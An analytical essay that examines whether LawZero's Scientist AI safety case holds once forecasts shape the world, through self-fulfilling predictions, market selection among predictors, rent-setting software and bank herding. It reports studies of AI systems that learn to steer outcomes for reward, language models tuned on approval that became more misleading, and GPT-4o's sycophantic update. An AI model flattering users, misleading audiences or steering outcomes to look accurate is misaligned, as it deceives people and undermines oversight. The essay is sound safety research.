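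The symmetry behind consequence-invariance has the same limit. It requires a training process to treat certain possible futures alike, but it takes the past as given, and each new dataset adds to that past. Once the florist has defaulted, her default is a fixed fact in the next predictor's training data, even if an earlier forecast caused it.

The limit on total harm, A_safe, may also reset with each version. It compares a deployment with a system that never answers, and for the second version both start in a world the first has already changed. Suppose each of 20 versions adds 0.1 to the log-odds of some harm, and the effects last. Every deployment stays within a limit of 0.1, but together they multiply the odds of harm by about seven. In principle, the first version's guardrail could predict this, because harm that occurs through later versions still counts. But it would have to forecast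 how developers will train and use versions that don't exist yet.

Scientist AI should do better than a model that repeats last year's figure. If the dataset contains past forecasts as well as past failures, the predictor can learn how forecasts affect failures. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers also create toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes, and include the results in the training data. A single lender with such a predictor could publish 14.3 without first making years of errors.

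For five lenders, this ability can make things worse. Suppose each lender publishes the forecast that would come true if the other four repeated their last one. If all start at 10, each of them calculates

(10 + 0.3 × 40) / 0.7 ≈ 31.4,

and in the following year about 68. These forecasts rise faster than those of the lenders who simply repeated the last figure. Each lender correctly allows for its own effect, but wrongly assumes that the others will stand still. Anticipating the others would not rescue them, because under this rule the only forecast that all five could publish and see come true is −20.

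### Learning from the outputs of earlier models

Later datasets will also contain text and forecasts that earlier models produced. If a model learns only from samples of its predecessor's output, rare cases can disappear, which researchers call model collapse. For example, if an event has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each output, about 37 percent of samples of 100 outputs will not include it. A model trained only on one of those samples might never produce the event, in which case its successors could not learn about it either.

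Developers can limit this problem by adding new data to each earlier dataset and keeping the original records, as the safety case describes. The safety case also requires them to label the sources of their data. If version 3 estimated a 12 percent risk for the bakery, the next predictor's training data would label that figure as version 3's estimate rather than as a measurement.

Labels are less useful for the florist's default, because it really happened. To learn from it correctly, the next predictor would also need records of the forecast and of the interest rate that followed.

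### When several forecasts could come true

Some questions have more than one self-fulfilling answer. Suppose lenders refinance the bakery if its published risk of default is below 10 percent and refuse otherwise. Its true risk is 6 percent with a new loan and 60 percent without one. A published forecast of either 6 or 60 percent would then be accurate.

If lenders use ordinary retraining, past defaults determine which of the two forecasts the model settles on. If 8 percent of similar firms defaulted last year, the model forecasts 8 percent, the bakery gets its loan, and later forecasts settle at 6 percent. If 12 percent defaulted, lenders refuse the loan and later forecasts settle at 60 percent. One bad year could therefore push a whole group of firms into the worse outcome, and retraining would keep them there.

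In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold looks for forecasts *q* that satisfy

*q* = the predictor's estimate, given that the scaffold publishes *q*.

If several forecasts satisfy the equation, the scaffold may choose the one that gives the harmful event the lowest probability. For the bakery, that would be 6 percent if default counted as the harm. If no forecast satisfies the equation, as with the shortcut, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. That might be a 50 percent chance of a jam, which would still be 50 points from what happens, so it may be better to publish nothing.

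Choosing the safer forecast has an advantage over leaving the result to history, but it means the scaffold selects outcomes, and the same criterion could push thousands of cases in one direction. Suppose a street has enough customers for only one of two bakeries, and whichever gets the better forecast will survive. Neither choice is safer, so the scaffold might decide by how well its forecasts fit past data, another criterion that Bengio and colleagues accept. Older firms have longer records, so this criterion could favour them on many streets. If the market kept favouring older firms despite disturbances, that would be system-level optimization caused by the scaffold's rule.

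An auditor can read such a rule, which is much easier than finding a hidden goal in a network. But the effect may only become visible when somebody compares decisions across many towns and lenders. The scaffold's control also depends on how much influence its forecast has. If 39 banks publish a forecast of 60 percent for the bakery and refuse to refinance it, the fortieth bank's forecast of 6 percent may be wrong.

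### Forecasting what would otherwise happen

Another way to deal with the loop is to predict something that the forecast does not change. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) argues that models that guide decisions should estimate counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would happen under a specified decision, whether or not anyone makes it. For example, a hospital's model would estimate whether a patient would die if treatment continued. If doctors stop treatment and the patient dies, the death does not confirm the forecast, because they never observed what would have happened with treatment.

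Mishler and Dalmasso show the advantage of predicting counterfactual outcomes in a simulated loan market. Low-income applicants have a 30 percent chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and about an 81 percent chance with one. If lenders approve 30 percent of them, about 45 percent become homeowners. If a new model leads lenders to approve 90 percent, about 76 percent become homeowners, and a model trained on the old results is badly wrong. Nothing about the applicants has changed, including their chances with and without a loan. Mishler and Dalmasso conclude that, under reasonable conditions, a model that predicts these counterfactual outcomes avoids the problem and does not need retraining.

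Learning these chances is harder than learning what usually happens, because each applicant either gets a loan or doesn't, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Developers have to compare applicants who got loans with similar ones who didn't, which works only if the data include everything that affected both the decision and the result. If every lender follows the model strictly, there may soon be no recent cases of firms like the bakery getting a loan.

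Mishler and Dalmasso also assume that one person's outcome does not depend on how decision-makers treat other people. That assumption is often reasonable for patients, but in a lending market the bakery's chances may depend on whether its suppliers and customers can borrow too. The model would then have to predict what would happen under a policy for the whole market.

Scientist AI can answer a similar question, because its guardrail compares publishing an answer with withholding it. A lender could therefore publish the number of failures it would expect if it published nothing. Bengio and colleagues say their approach was partly inspired by earlier proposals to disconnect an AI system from the effects of its answers.

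With five lenders, the result depends on whose forecasts the question leaves out. If each lender leaves out only its own, it still counts the effects of the other four, and the forecasts go 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising. If every lender instead asks what would happen with no forecasts at all, the answer is 10 every year, and failures stay at 25. But the published forecasts are then too low by 15 every year, so each lender has a reason to return to forecasting what will actually happen.

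## Does choosing among predictors by their results bring steering back?

Retraining avoids rewarding a predictor for changing the world only as long as nobody keeps or drops predictors based on how they performed in use. Requirement 3.36 forbids developers to make such choices in training, but it does not stop a bank from making them by canceling a contract.

### Selection outside the training code

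Bengio and colleagues' formal requirement applies the ban only to a single training process. Their introduction to the safety case also excludes any loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors".

An ordinary software market can violate the broad form even when every developer follows the narrow one. Banks renew their contracts with the vendor whose forecasts were most accurate last year. Investors fund the vendor with the most renewals, and that vendor bases its next model on its best-selling design and drops the others. Nobody in this process has changed a loss function or wants a predictor that steers.

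LawZero's theorem still holds in such a market, because it is about what a training run produces. But the predictors in use ten years later are the ones left after many choices, and the theorem doesn't bound how many of those are dangerous.

Choosing among predictors can multiply the risk of getting a dangerous one by at most the number trained. If a developer trains five predictors independently and keeps one, by whatever test, the chance that it is dangerous is at most five times the chance for a single run, because the developer can only pick a dangerous predictor if at least one of the five is dangerous. A risk of 1 in 5 million per run becomes at most 1 in a million.

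Now suppose the developer makes five variants of the winner, keeps the best, and repeats this for ten rounds. Each choice can multiply the chance by up to five, compared with picking a variant at random, so the total factor could reach 5¹⁰, or about 10 million. A bound of 1 in 5 million then guarantees nothing. Real selection would be much less efficient. Still, although one choice among finished predictors raises the chance only a little, a series of choices can raise it a lot if each winner passes on its peculiarities.

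### How a trait spreads without anyone wanting it

The biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why buyers might prefer a predictor that steers. A forecast of 0.75 comes true exactly, but a forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower average error because of its effect on the coin. A scaffold that looks for a forecast that will come true publishes 0.75, but a buyer who chooses the predictor with the lowest error on its track record ends up with one that publishes 0.83.

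Biologists describe how selection changes a population with the Price equation. Applied to a market, it reads

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*.

Here *z* is how much of some trait a version has, and *Z* is the average of *z* over all customers. The growth factor *w* is the number of customers a version will have next quarter for each one it has now, and *W* is its average. The first term is the covariance between the trait and growth, so it is positive if versions with more of the trait gain customers faster. The second term, an average over customers, covers changes within each version, such as the trait weakening when a developer retrains it.

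In words, the average trait changes because some versions gain customers at the expense of others and because the versions themselves change. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whether or not anyone intends the result.

Suppose one version of a credit model tends to make its own forecasts come true. It starts with 1 percent of the market. Its forecasts look slightly more accurate than the rest, so it has 1.1 customers next quarter for each one it has now, while the other versions keep theirs. Let *z* be 1 for this version and 0 for the others, and assume for the moment that retraining does not change the trait. If *p* is the version's market share, the Price equation gives

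change in *p* = 0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 + 0.1*p*).

In the first quarter the share rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. Once the version has half the market, it gains 2.4 points a quarter. Its odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, grow by 10 percent every quarter, so after 50 quarters they are

(1/99) × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 1.19,

which is a share of about 54 percent. It had about 10 percent after 25 quarters and will have more than 99 percent after 100.

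This market optimizes in Flint's sense. It moves towards the self-fulfilling version from any starting share above zero, and if a scandal halves that version's odds, the odds recover in a little over seven quarters. This happens even though the buyers wanted accuracy and the vendor may not know why its model sells.

Which versions the market selects depends on how buyers measure success. If buyers reward accuracy, they favour versions that make borrowers predictable, and a firm that is certain to fail is as predictable as one certain to survive. If they reward profit on loans, they favour versions whose effects raise that profit. Neither measure gives a predictor the goal of gaining power, so this is a weaker form of steering than the kind people fear from scheming AI agents.

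### An outer loop that uncovered steering

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested on a small scale whether selection can bring steering back. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a learning system causes in its own future data. They call an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

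Their simplest experiment is almost a pure prediction task. A learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right forecast for each is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the other number's randomness next time. If that number normally has a variance of 1, this lowers the total error. Ordinary training adjusts the learner only to reduce its present error, so it should never discover this strategy.

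In the other test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues designed the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should defect. Cooperation is a sign that it is giving up points now to gain more later.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the program overwrites the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. It measures performance the same way the inner training does.

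The learners almost never pursued the hidden incentive in either test without the outer loop, but they often did with it, especially when the population was large (up to 1,000 learners in the prisoner's dilemma) and the intervals between rounds of copying were short. Large populations are more likely to contain a few learners that happen to sacrifice present performance, and frequent copying lets those learners spread before ordinary training corrects them.

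The result held even when the program copied learners after every step and so could not have been rewarding performance over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the cause was a correlation between a learner's actions on successive steps. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which raises its current score.

That explanation led them to a case that needs no outer loop. They ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. It still cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only because they had chosen starting conditions that made this possible. Unlike a predictor trained on a fixed dataset, Q-learning gathers its own data as it acts.

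A third experiment more closely resembles a real product. A program recommends news to ten types of user, and each article it shows to one type makes those users more interested in the article's topic. Users also become more or less loyal to the service depending on whether they like what they see. Krueger and colleagues selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy alone, copying only their weights. The selected recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed the mix of users faster and changed the users' interests more.

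Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, and selection only increased it. At equal accuracy, the selected recommenders caused more drift than the others when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below. This may mean that only fairly good predictors can improve their results by changing their audience, which would be worrying for very capable ones, but a toy model with one-layer networks can't settle that.

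Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits the next one to arrive. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without selection, though up to 20 percent of moves were still cooperative with ten learners and copying at every step. It did not help in the news simulation.

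A bank could imitate this by moving its vendors between regions every year, which would make it harder for a vendor to profit from effects that appear later. This would not help with the coin, where the forecast changes the outcome the buyer uses to score it.

The experiments support this section's central claim that selection can bring out steering even when it uses the same measure of accuracy as training. They provide less evidence about how often this happens in a market. Five vendors on yearly contracts are a small population with long intervals between selections, and the effect was weakest under those conditions.

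### Systems tuned on approval

Language models provide evidence at a larger scale, but in these cases the selection is part of the training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion weights, compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

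They then used GPT-4o to look for falsehoods and other harmful content. With the second method, the results were:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untuned model | Messages flagged as misleading, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
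| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One tuned model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't list the material. Real people also preferred the tuned Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

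Some of these increases are weak. El and Zou ran the check for falsehoods three times, and two of the runs found no change in Llama's sales pitches after tuning. When they described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased, but disinformation in the election task did not increase on average. They also note that real customers may know enough to punish a false claim, which simulated customers cannot do.

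El and Zou's simpler technique needs no explicit reward. It discards the losing messages and trains on the winners with an ordinary log-likelihood loss. That loss has no term for winning, so all the pressure to win comes from somebody's choice of which examples to keep. A goal-free predictor could therefore acquire a bias from its data even if nothing in its training code rewards that bias. This is why the safety case separately requires that nobody choose the data or the prior to bring about an effect.

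OpenAI ran into the same pressure with ChatGPT, which has a huge audience. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

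The decision to launch is even more relevant here than the reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy at the time.

Both cases involve systems that write to please and that learned from approval, which Requirement 3.36 bans, so neither shows that a goal-free predictor would drift. If LawZero trained its own model, it could not use the ratings or choose between versions by live comparison, which most software companies consider good practice.

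User feedback also helped OpenAI decide to withdraw the update, so selection by results can remove bad versions as well as spread them. But a self-fulfilling forecast is harder to notice than flattery in a conversation, because it looks like a good forecast.

### Whether the conditions hold for goal-free predictors

A selection loop can spread steering only if versions differ in ways that last from one release to the next, those differences affect their results, and there are enough rounds of selection. Defenders of the single-system view can reply that Scientist AI predictors would hardly meet these conditions, because they would be few and audited, and would all closely approximate the same posterior.

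Much of this reply is right. Developers who train each version from scratch on fixed data do not pass on the previous version's accidental errors, which makes the second term in the Price equation negative. Suppose retraining or an audit removes the self-fulfilling trait from a fraction *r* of the customers' models each quarter. While the trait is rare, its odds are multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − *r*) each quarter, so it dies out if *r* is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Full retraining towards the posterior should remove an accidental trait much faster than that.

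Selection is also weaker when the versions are similar. If growth rises in proportion to the trait, the first term of the Price equation is proportional to the trait's variance, so halving the differences between versions cuts the change per round to a quarter. Small differences are also harder for buyers to detect. With 500 coin tosses each, the forecaster that publishes 0.83 beats the one that publishes 0.75 only about 60 percent of the time, because luck hides most of its advantage. A buyer would need nearly 30,000 tosses to pick the better forecaster reliably, or about 440,000 if it published 0.76 instead of 0.83.

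An auditor, by contrast, could catch the 0.83 forecaster quickly by comparing its forecasts with how often the coin lands heads. That happens about 77 percent of the time, and 500 tosses are usually enough to reveal a gap of about 6 points. So auditors need much less data to detect a predictor that gains by distorting its forecasts than buyers need to reward it.

The reply fails where several forecasts can come true. Suppose again that lenders refinance the bakery only if its published risk of default is below 10 percent, and that its risk with a new loan is 6 percent. This time, its risk without one is 99 percent. Vendor A's scaffold publishes 6 percent and vendor B's publishes 99 percent. Both use the same predictor, both forecasts are honest, and both pass the auditor's test. But the average squared error is 0.056 for A and 0.010 for B, so B looks more accurate. A bank that chooses its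 vendor by accuracy will therefore choose B, even though B's forecasts lead lenders to refuse loans that would probably have kept bakeries open.

LawZero's design would let A's scaffold select the safer forecast by a rule that an auditor could read, but this would not help A keep its customers. A bank that judged predictors by its own profits might stay with A, because loans to firms that survive earn interest. Whether A keeps its customers therefore depends on which results banks measure.

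A scaffold's rule also persists from one release to the next much more reliably than a network's accidental errors, because programmers copy it. The same is true of a vendor's prior, choice of data sources and method of rewriting them. Bengio and colleagues think it very unlikely that a dataset would steer the world by accident. That is plausible for one dataset, but less clear for a line of datasets whose owners stayed in business because their forecasts did well, since the surviving datasets are no longer a random sample.

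Whether there are enough rounds depends on how fast buyers switch. At one round per quarter, 50 rounds take twelve and a half years, and few software products last that long without a redesign that could remove the trait. El and Zou expect that software agents may come to do much of the buying. An agent that compared vendors every day could go through 50 rounds in under two months, though it would have less data for each comparison.

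Outside selection seems unlikely to bring back hidden steering in well-audited predictors that developers retrain from scratch. The greater risk is in the parts people design around the predictor, where differences are large, lasting and visible to customers.

### Buyers may prefer agents

Vendors will advertise programs that act for their customers, so customers will not have to find one by accident. Suppose one vendor sells a bank a predictor that estimates the probability that each borrower will default. Another sells the same predictor inside a program that also sets interest rates, writes to late payers and learns which letters bring in money. The second product replaces staff, so many banks may prefer it even though its forecasts are no better.

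Bengio and colleagues allow a scaffold to call an untrusted agentic model and use the predictor as a guardrail, which can make the whole system an agent. They require explicit, audited criteria for the scaffold's choices, so a vendor that follows their design would have to state what its letter-writing program is meant to achieve. A competitor could buy or copy the predictor and use it without stating this.

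The same pressure applies to the guardrail. A vendor that raises the threshold α from 0.1 to 0.2 withholds fewer answers. Its customers notice the convenience right away, but the extra risk may fall on other people and take years to show.

We can only guess how strongly buyers would favour such products. But an agentic scaffold would be much easier to select for than a slight tendency towards self-fulfilling forecasts, because buyers can see it before they sign and programmers can copy it exactly. If the odds of a product having such a scaffold grew by 50 percent a quarter, products with one would go from 1 percent of the market to half of it in less than three years.

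## What happens when competing firms rely on the same forecasts?

American landlords have been buying pricing programs that include forecasts since about 2005. Rents can rise without anyone retraining or selecting the predictors in these programs, because the landlords who use them already want more revenue. Banks that use similar risk models can also do damage together, even though each only wants to protect itself. In both industries the goals belong to the institutions, and the record goes back decades.

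### Rent-setting software

RealPage is the largest supplier of software that sets rents for American apartment buildings. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), its newest product relies on three models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment at a particular property. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord has approved a renewal offer and one after. A goal-free predictor could make all three estimates. The software around the models, a scaffold, combines these estimates with other inputs and recommends a rent.

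What the scaffold recommends depends on which question it asks. Suppose a landlord has 100 apartments, and an honest predictor gives these answers:

| Rents | Apartments this landlord lets | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges $1,500 | 95 | $142,500 |
| This landlord charges $1,550, the others $1,500 | 87 | $134,850 |
| Everyone charges $1,550 | 93 | $144,150 |
| This landlord charges $1,500, the others $1,550 | 100 | $150,000 |

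A program that predicts the effect of one landlord alone raising the rent will recommend against it, while one that predicts the effect of all its customers raising their rents will recommend that they all do so. The last row shows that each landlord could then gain by undercutting the rest, so the higher rent lasts only if most of them follow the recommendation. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a press report that managers accepted 80 to 90 percent of RealPage's recommendations. According to the paper, outsiders can't tell which of the two effects RealPage's software predicts.

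The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. It alleged that competing landlords had agreed to share confidential data, including rental applications, signed leases and occupancy, through RealPage's software and to use the software to align their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

Some of the alleged alignment came from simple pricing rules, which RealPage called "guardrails" (unrelated to LawZero's guardrail). One rule used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each rent. The software would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. Suppose the models alone would lead to rents of $1,400, $1,500 and $1,600 equally often. With a hard floor at $1,450 and a soft ceiling at $1,550, the average recommendation rises from $1,500 to about $1,517, even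 though the forecasts are unbiased.

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the deal involved no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. A federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage can keep all three models under the settlement, but it has to change what goes into them and what happens to their output:

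- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- The software must let rents fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may rise above the ceiling, and each landlord must set that percentage.
- RealPage may not require or reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.

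A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) said the settlement gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". Tenants have had more success in their own lawsuit. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The money comes from 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing. The case against RealPage itself continues, according to the Swedish outlet Realtid (*Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*).

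### What the software did to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim collected data on about 37,000 apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, and worked out which managers had adopted pricing software and when. They found two effects. First, users of the software responded faster to the market. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, they charged less than comparable buildings and had fewer empty apartments, and in the recovery they charged more and had more empty apartments.

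The second effect looks more like coordination. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and filled fewer apartments. Faster responses alone would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also raise rents and lower occupancy, so Calder-Wang and Kim also ran a formal test.

The researchers first estimated how renters choose between buildings. They then compared two theories, that each landlord maximises its own profit and that all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Each theory implies a markup, and subtracting this from the rent gives the landlord's implied cost. If a theory is right, its implied costs should not vary with things that affect only demand. For the period before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, the joint-profit theory fitted better among users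 of the same software, but the researchers found no significant coordination between users of different software.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate in their paper that the added markup in 2019 was $25 per apartment per month, but their slides from the same month give $53. These are about 2 and 4 percent of the average rent in their ten-city sample, which was $1,431. The paper gives a total of $1.5 billion a year, though $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.3 billion.

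The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated the cost at $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain.

### Who steered the rents?

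This record could mean that the predictor steered rents upward, that the firms did so with its help, or that nobody did and the higher rents resulted from separate decisions.

There is little evidence that the predictor steered. The Justice Department describes models that estimate the chances of applications and renewals, and its complaints are about data sharing and pricing rules. Nobody outside RealPage knows exactly how the software computes a rent, so it may use a steering model, but the case can be explained without one.

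If the allegations are true, people at the firms deliberately pushed rents up by choosing rules that favoured increases, and landlords knew that their competitors used the same product. The department says both RealPage and landlords explained this by saying that a rising tide raises all ships. The finding that the effect appears among users of the same software also fits this account. However, Calder-Wang and Kim stress that their test detects prices consistent with maximising joint profit, not an act of coordination, and no court has ruled on whether RealPage broke the law.

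Rents may also change without anyone steering them, since landlords with better information about demand may charge different rents even if each acts only in its own interest. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes a way to distinguish this from collusion. It works out what costs could explain the observed rents if landlords had only shared information, whatever that information was. Rents too high to be explained this way would require something more, such as landlords punishing a rival that undercuts them.

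The tenant pays the same rent under the second and third readings, but different changes would lower it. If the firms steered, changing the pricing rules should help, but if better information raised rents by itself, landlords could still charge more under symmetrical rules.

### Prudent banks and endogenous risk

Financial risk models provide a clearer example of harm that no firm wanted. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses the term "endogenous risk" for risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies, as opposed to shocks from outside, such as an earthquake.

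They begin with London's Millennium Bridge, which started to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Each walker pushes the bridge sideways only slightly, and the pushes of a crowd normally cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which made it move more. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and ten more made it grow sharply. If the walkers had moved independently, the chance of a thousand of them falling into step would have been negligible, because it is a product of many small numbers. LawZero's illustration with 10,000 independent errors uses the same arithmetic.

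Banks can become synchronized in the same way. Suppose ten banks hold the same bond, and each follows a sensible rule of never holding so much that a repeat of the worst recent day would lose it more than $5 million. The worst recent one-day fall was 4 percent, so each bank holds $125 million. Suppose also that every $30 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent.

1. Bad news lowers the price by 5 percent. Each holding is now worth about $119 million, but the new limit is $5 million divided by 5 percent, or $100 million. Each bank sells about $19 million.
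2. Together the banks sell $187.5 million, and the price falls by another 6.25 percent. This is now the worst recent day, so the limit drops to $80 million. Each holding is worth about $94 million, and each bank sells nearly $14 million more.
3. These sales lower the price by another 4.6 percent. The banks are then within their limits and stop.

The news justified a 5 percent fall, but the price fell 15 percent. If only one bank had followed the rule, the total fall would have been 5.6 percent. With twenty banks, it would have been about 48 percent. Each bank's model also gave a correct warning, because a worse day did follow.

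The predictive model did not steer anything, since it only outputs the worst recent fall. Each bank steered its own holding towards a limit, and their sales together caused the crash, though none of them wanted a lower price. The crash was not system-level optimization either, because different bad news would leave the price at another level and nothing would pull it back to 15 percent below the start.

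Danielsson and Shin compare the error in such models to treating poker as roulette. A roulette player can learn the odds from past spins because the bets do not affect the wheel, but in poker the outcome depends on what the other players do. They say this mistake does little harm in calm markets, when traders hold diverse positions, but a lot of harm in a crisis, when banks most need the models.

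They also criticise regulators for supervising each institution on its own. This approach rests on the belief that the financial system must be safe if every institution is, which a later paper, *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, calls a fallacy of composition. Its example is that prudent behaviour by each institution can make a crisis worse for all of them.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The stock market crash of October 19, 1987, involved a mechanical rule of this kind. Many fund managers wanted the protection of a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. These contracts existed only for well-established markets and fairly short periods, so managers copied their effect with portfolio insurance, a technique that used a formula to sell shares when prices fell and buy when prices rose.

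The formula works if the fund can trade at the current price without moving it. That assumption was reasonable for one fund, but by the best estimates, about $100 billion followed formal programs, around 3 percent of the market's value before the crash. Danielsson and Shin think this figure understates the pressure, because other investors followed informal rules with the same effect.

From Wednesday to Friday of the week before the crash, the market fell by around 10 percent. Under their formulas, funds should have sold about $12 billion, but they had sold only about $4 billion. Some managers adjusted their holdings only once a day, at the opening, to save on trading costs. Much of the remaining $8 billion therefore still had to be sold on Monday morning, and there were too few buyers for the market to work normally.

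A government inquiry, the Brady Commission, attributed the size and speed of the fall to portfolio insurance and similar techniques. The formula could not steer because it was a fixed calculation. The fund managers did steer, but towards protecting their own clients, and the protection failed because so many managers sought it at once. Like the case of the ten banks, this crash mostly fits the third reading.

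### What regulators have found about AI

Financial regulators worry that AI could make such episodes more likely if many firms rely on a few similar models. Language models from different companies often share errors, so buying from different vendors may not solve the problem.

The evidence so far is thin. In October 2025, the G20's Financial Stability Board (FSB) published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Its press release (Financial Stability Board, 2025) highlights financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers. But the report lists market correlations among the dangers that are "particularly difficult to monitor", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), partly because of a lack of data and the secrecy around the models. A presentation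 by Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, said that AI adoption was not yet transformational but could amplify existing weaknesses.

Regulators' warnings in 2026 have focused on cyberattacks. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, told G20 ministers in August that the cyber risk from advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or affects technology they share. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also links recent AI advances to cyber and operational risks. It describes crowded positions too, with a narrow group of AI-related companies driving up share prices and hedge funds borrowing heavily to invest in shares. But these bets on AI companies do not show that investors are taking the same advice from AI models.

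None of this supports a claim that AI forecasts have already caused herding on a dangerous scale. Regulators lack the data that would show whether they have, so nobody can yet tell which of the three readings is right.

The FSB's October 2026 guidance leaves much of the work to individual firms. According to PYMNTS in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB asks each firm's board to oversee AI and each firm to manage the risks of its own systems. It also tells firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including reduced competitiveness. That is sensible advice for one bank, but if all banks follow it, they may adopt similar models at about the same time.

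### Does institutional harm count against the predictor?

Someone who takes the single-system view can accept all of this and still deny that it affects LawZero's case. Cartels and market panics are much older than machine learning. Landlords who use honest forecasts to raise rents together are misusing them, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse. When prudent banks all sell at once, the result is an ordinary market failure of a kind economists already study. Neither case is evidence about the theorem's subject, which is the chance that training produces a predictor whose own errors make it dangerous.

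There are good practical reasons to keep the two questions separate. An auditor who examines a network for hidden goals cannot also investigate every landlord in the country. A safety case that had to cover everything customers might do would never be finished, and it would give customers an excuse for their own conduct. The Justice Department directed its demands at the pricing product and the people around it and let the three predictive models stay in use, roughly as the single-system view would recommend.

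At the population level, somebody still has to decide whether to deploy the predictor, and they have to count all the harm it would cause. The risk rule in the bond example is nearly harmless when one bank uses it but disastrous when twenty do. A safety case for the rule therefore has to include how many institutions will act on its output.

More accurate forecasts can also add to the harm. In the rent example, the program can recommend a profitable joint increase only because it can predict how many tenants will leave. With poor forecasts, it might set the rent too high and lose money for its customers. Replacing RealPage's models with a perfectly honest Scientist AI would remove any hidden bias in the forecasts, but it might also make the joint increase more precise.

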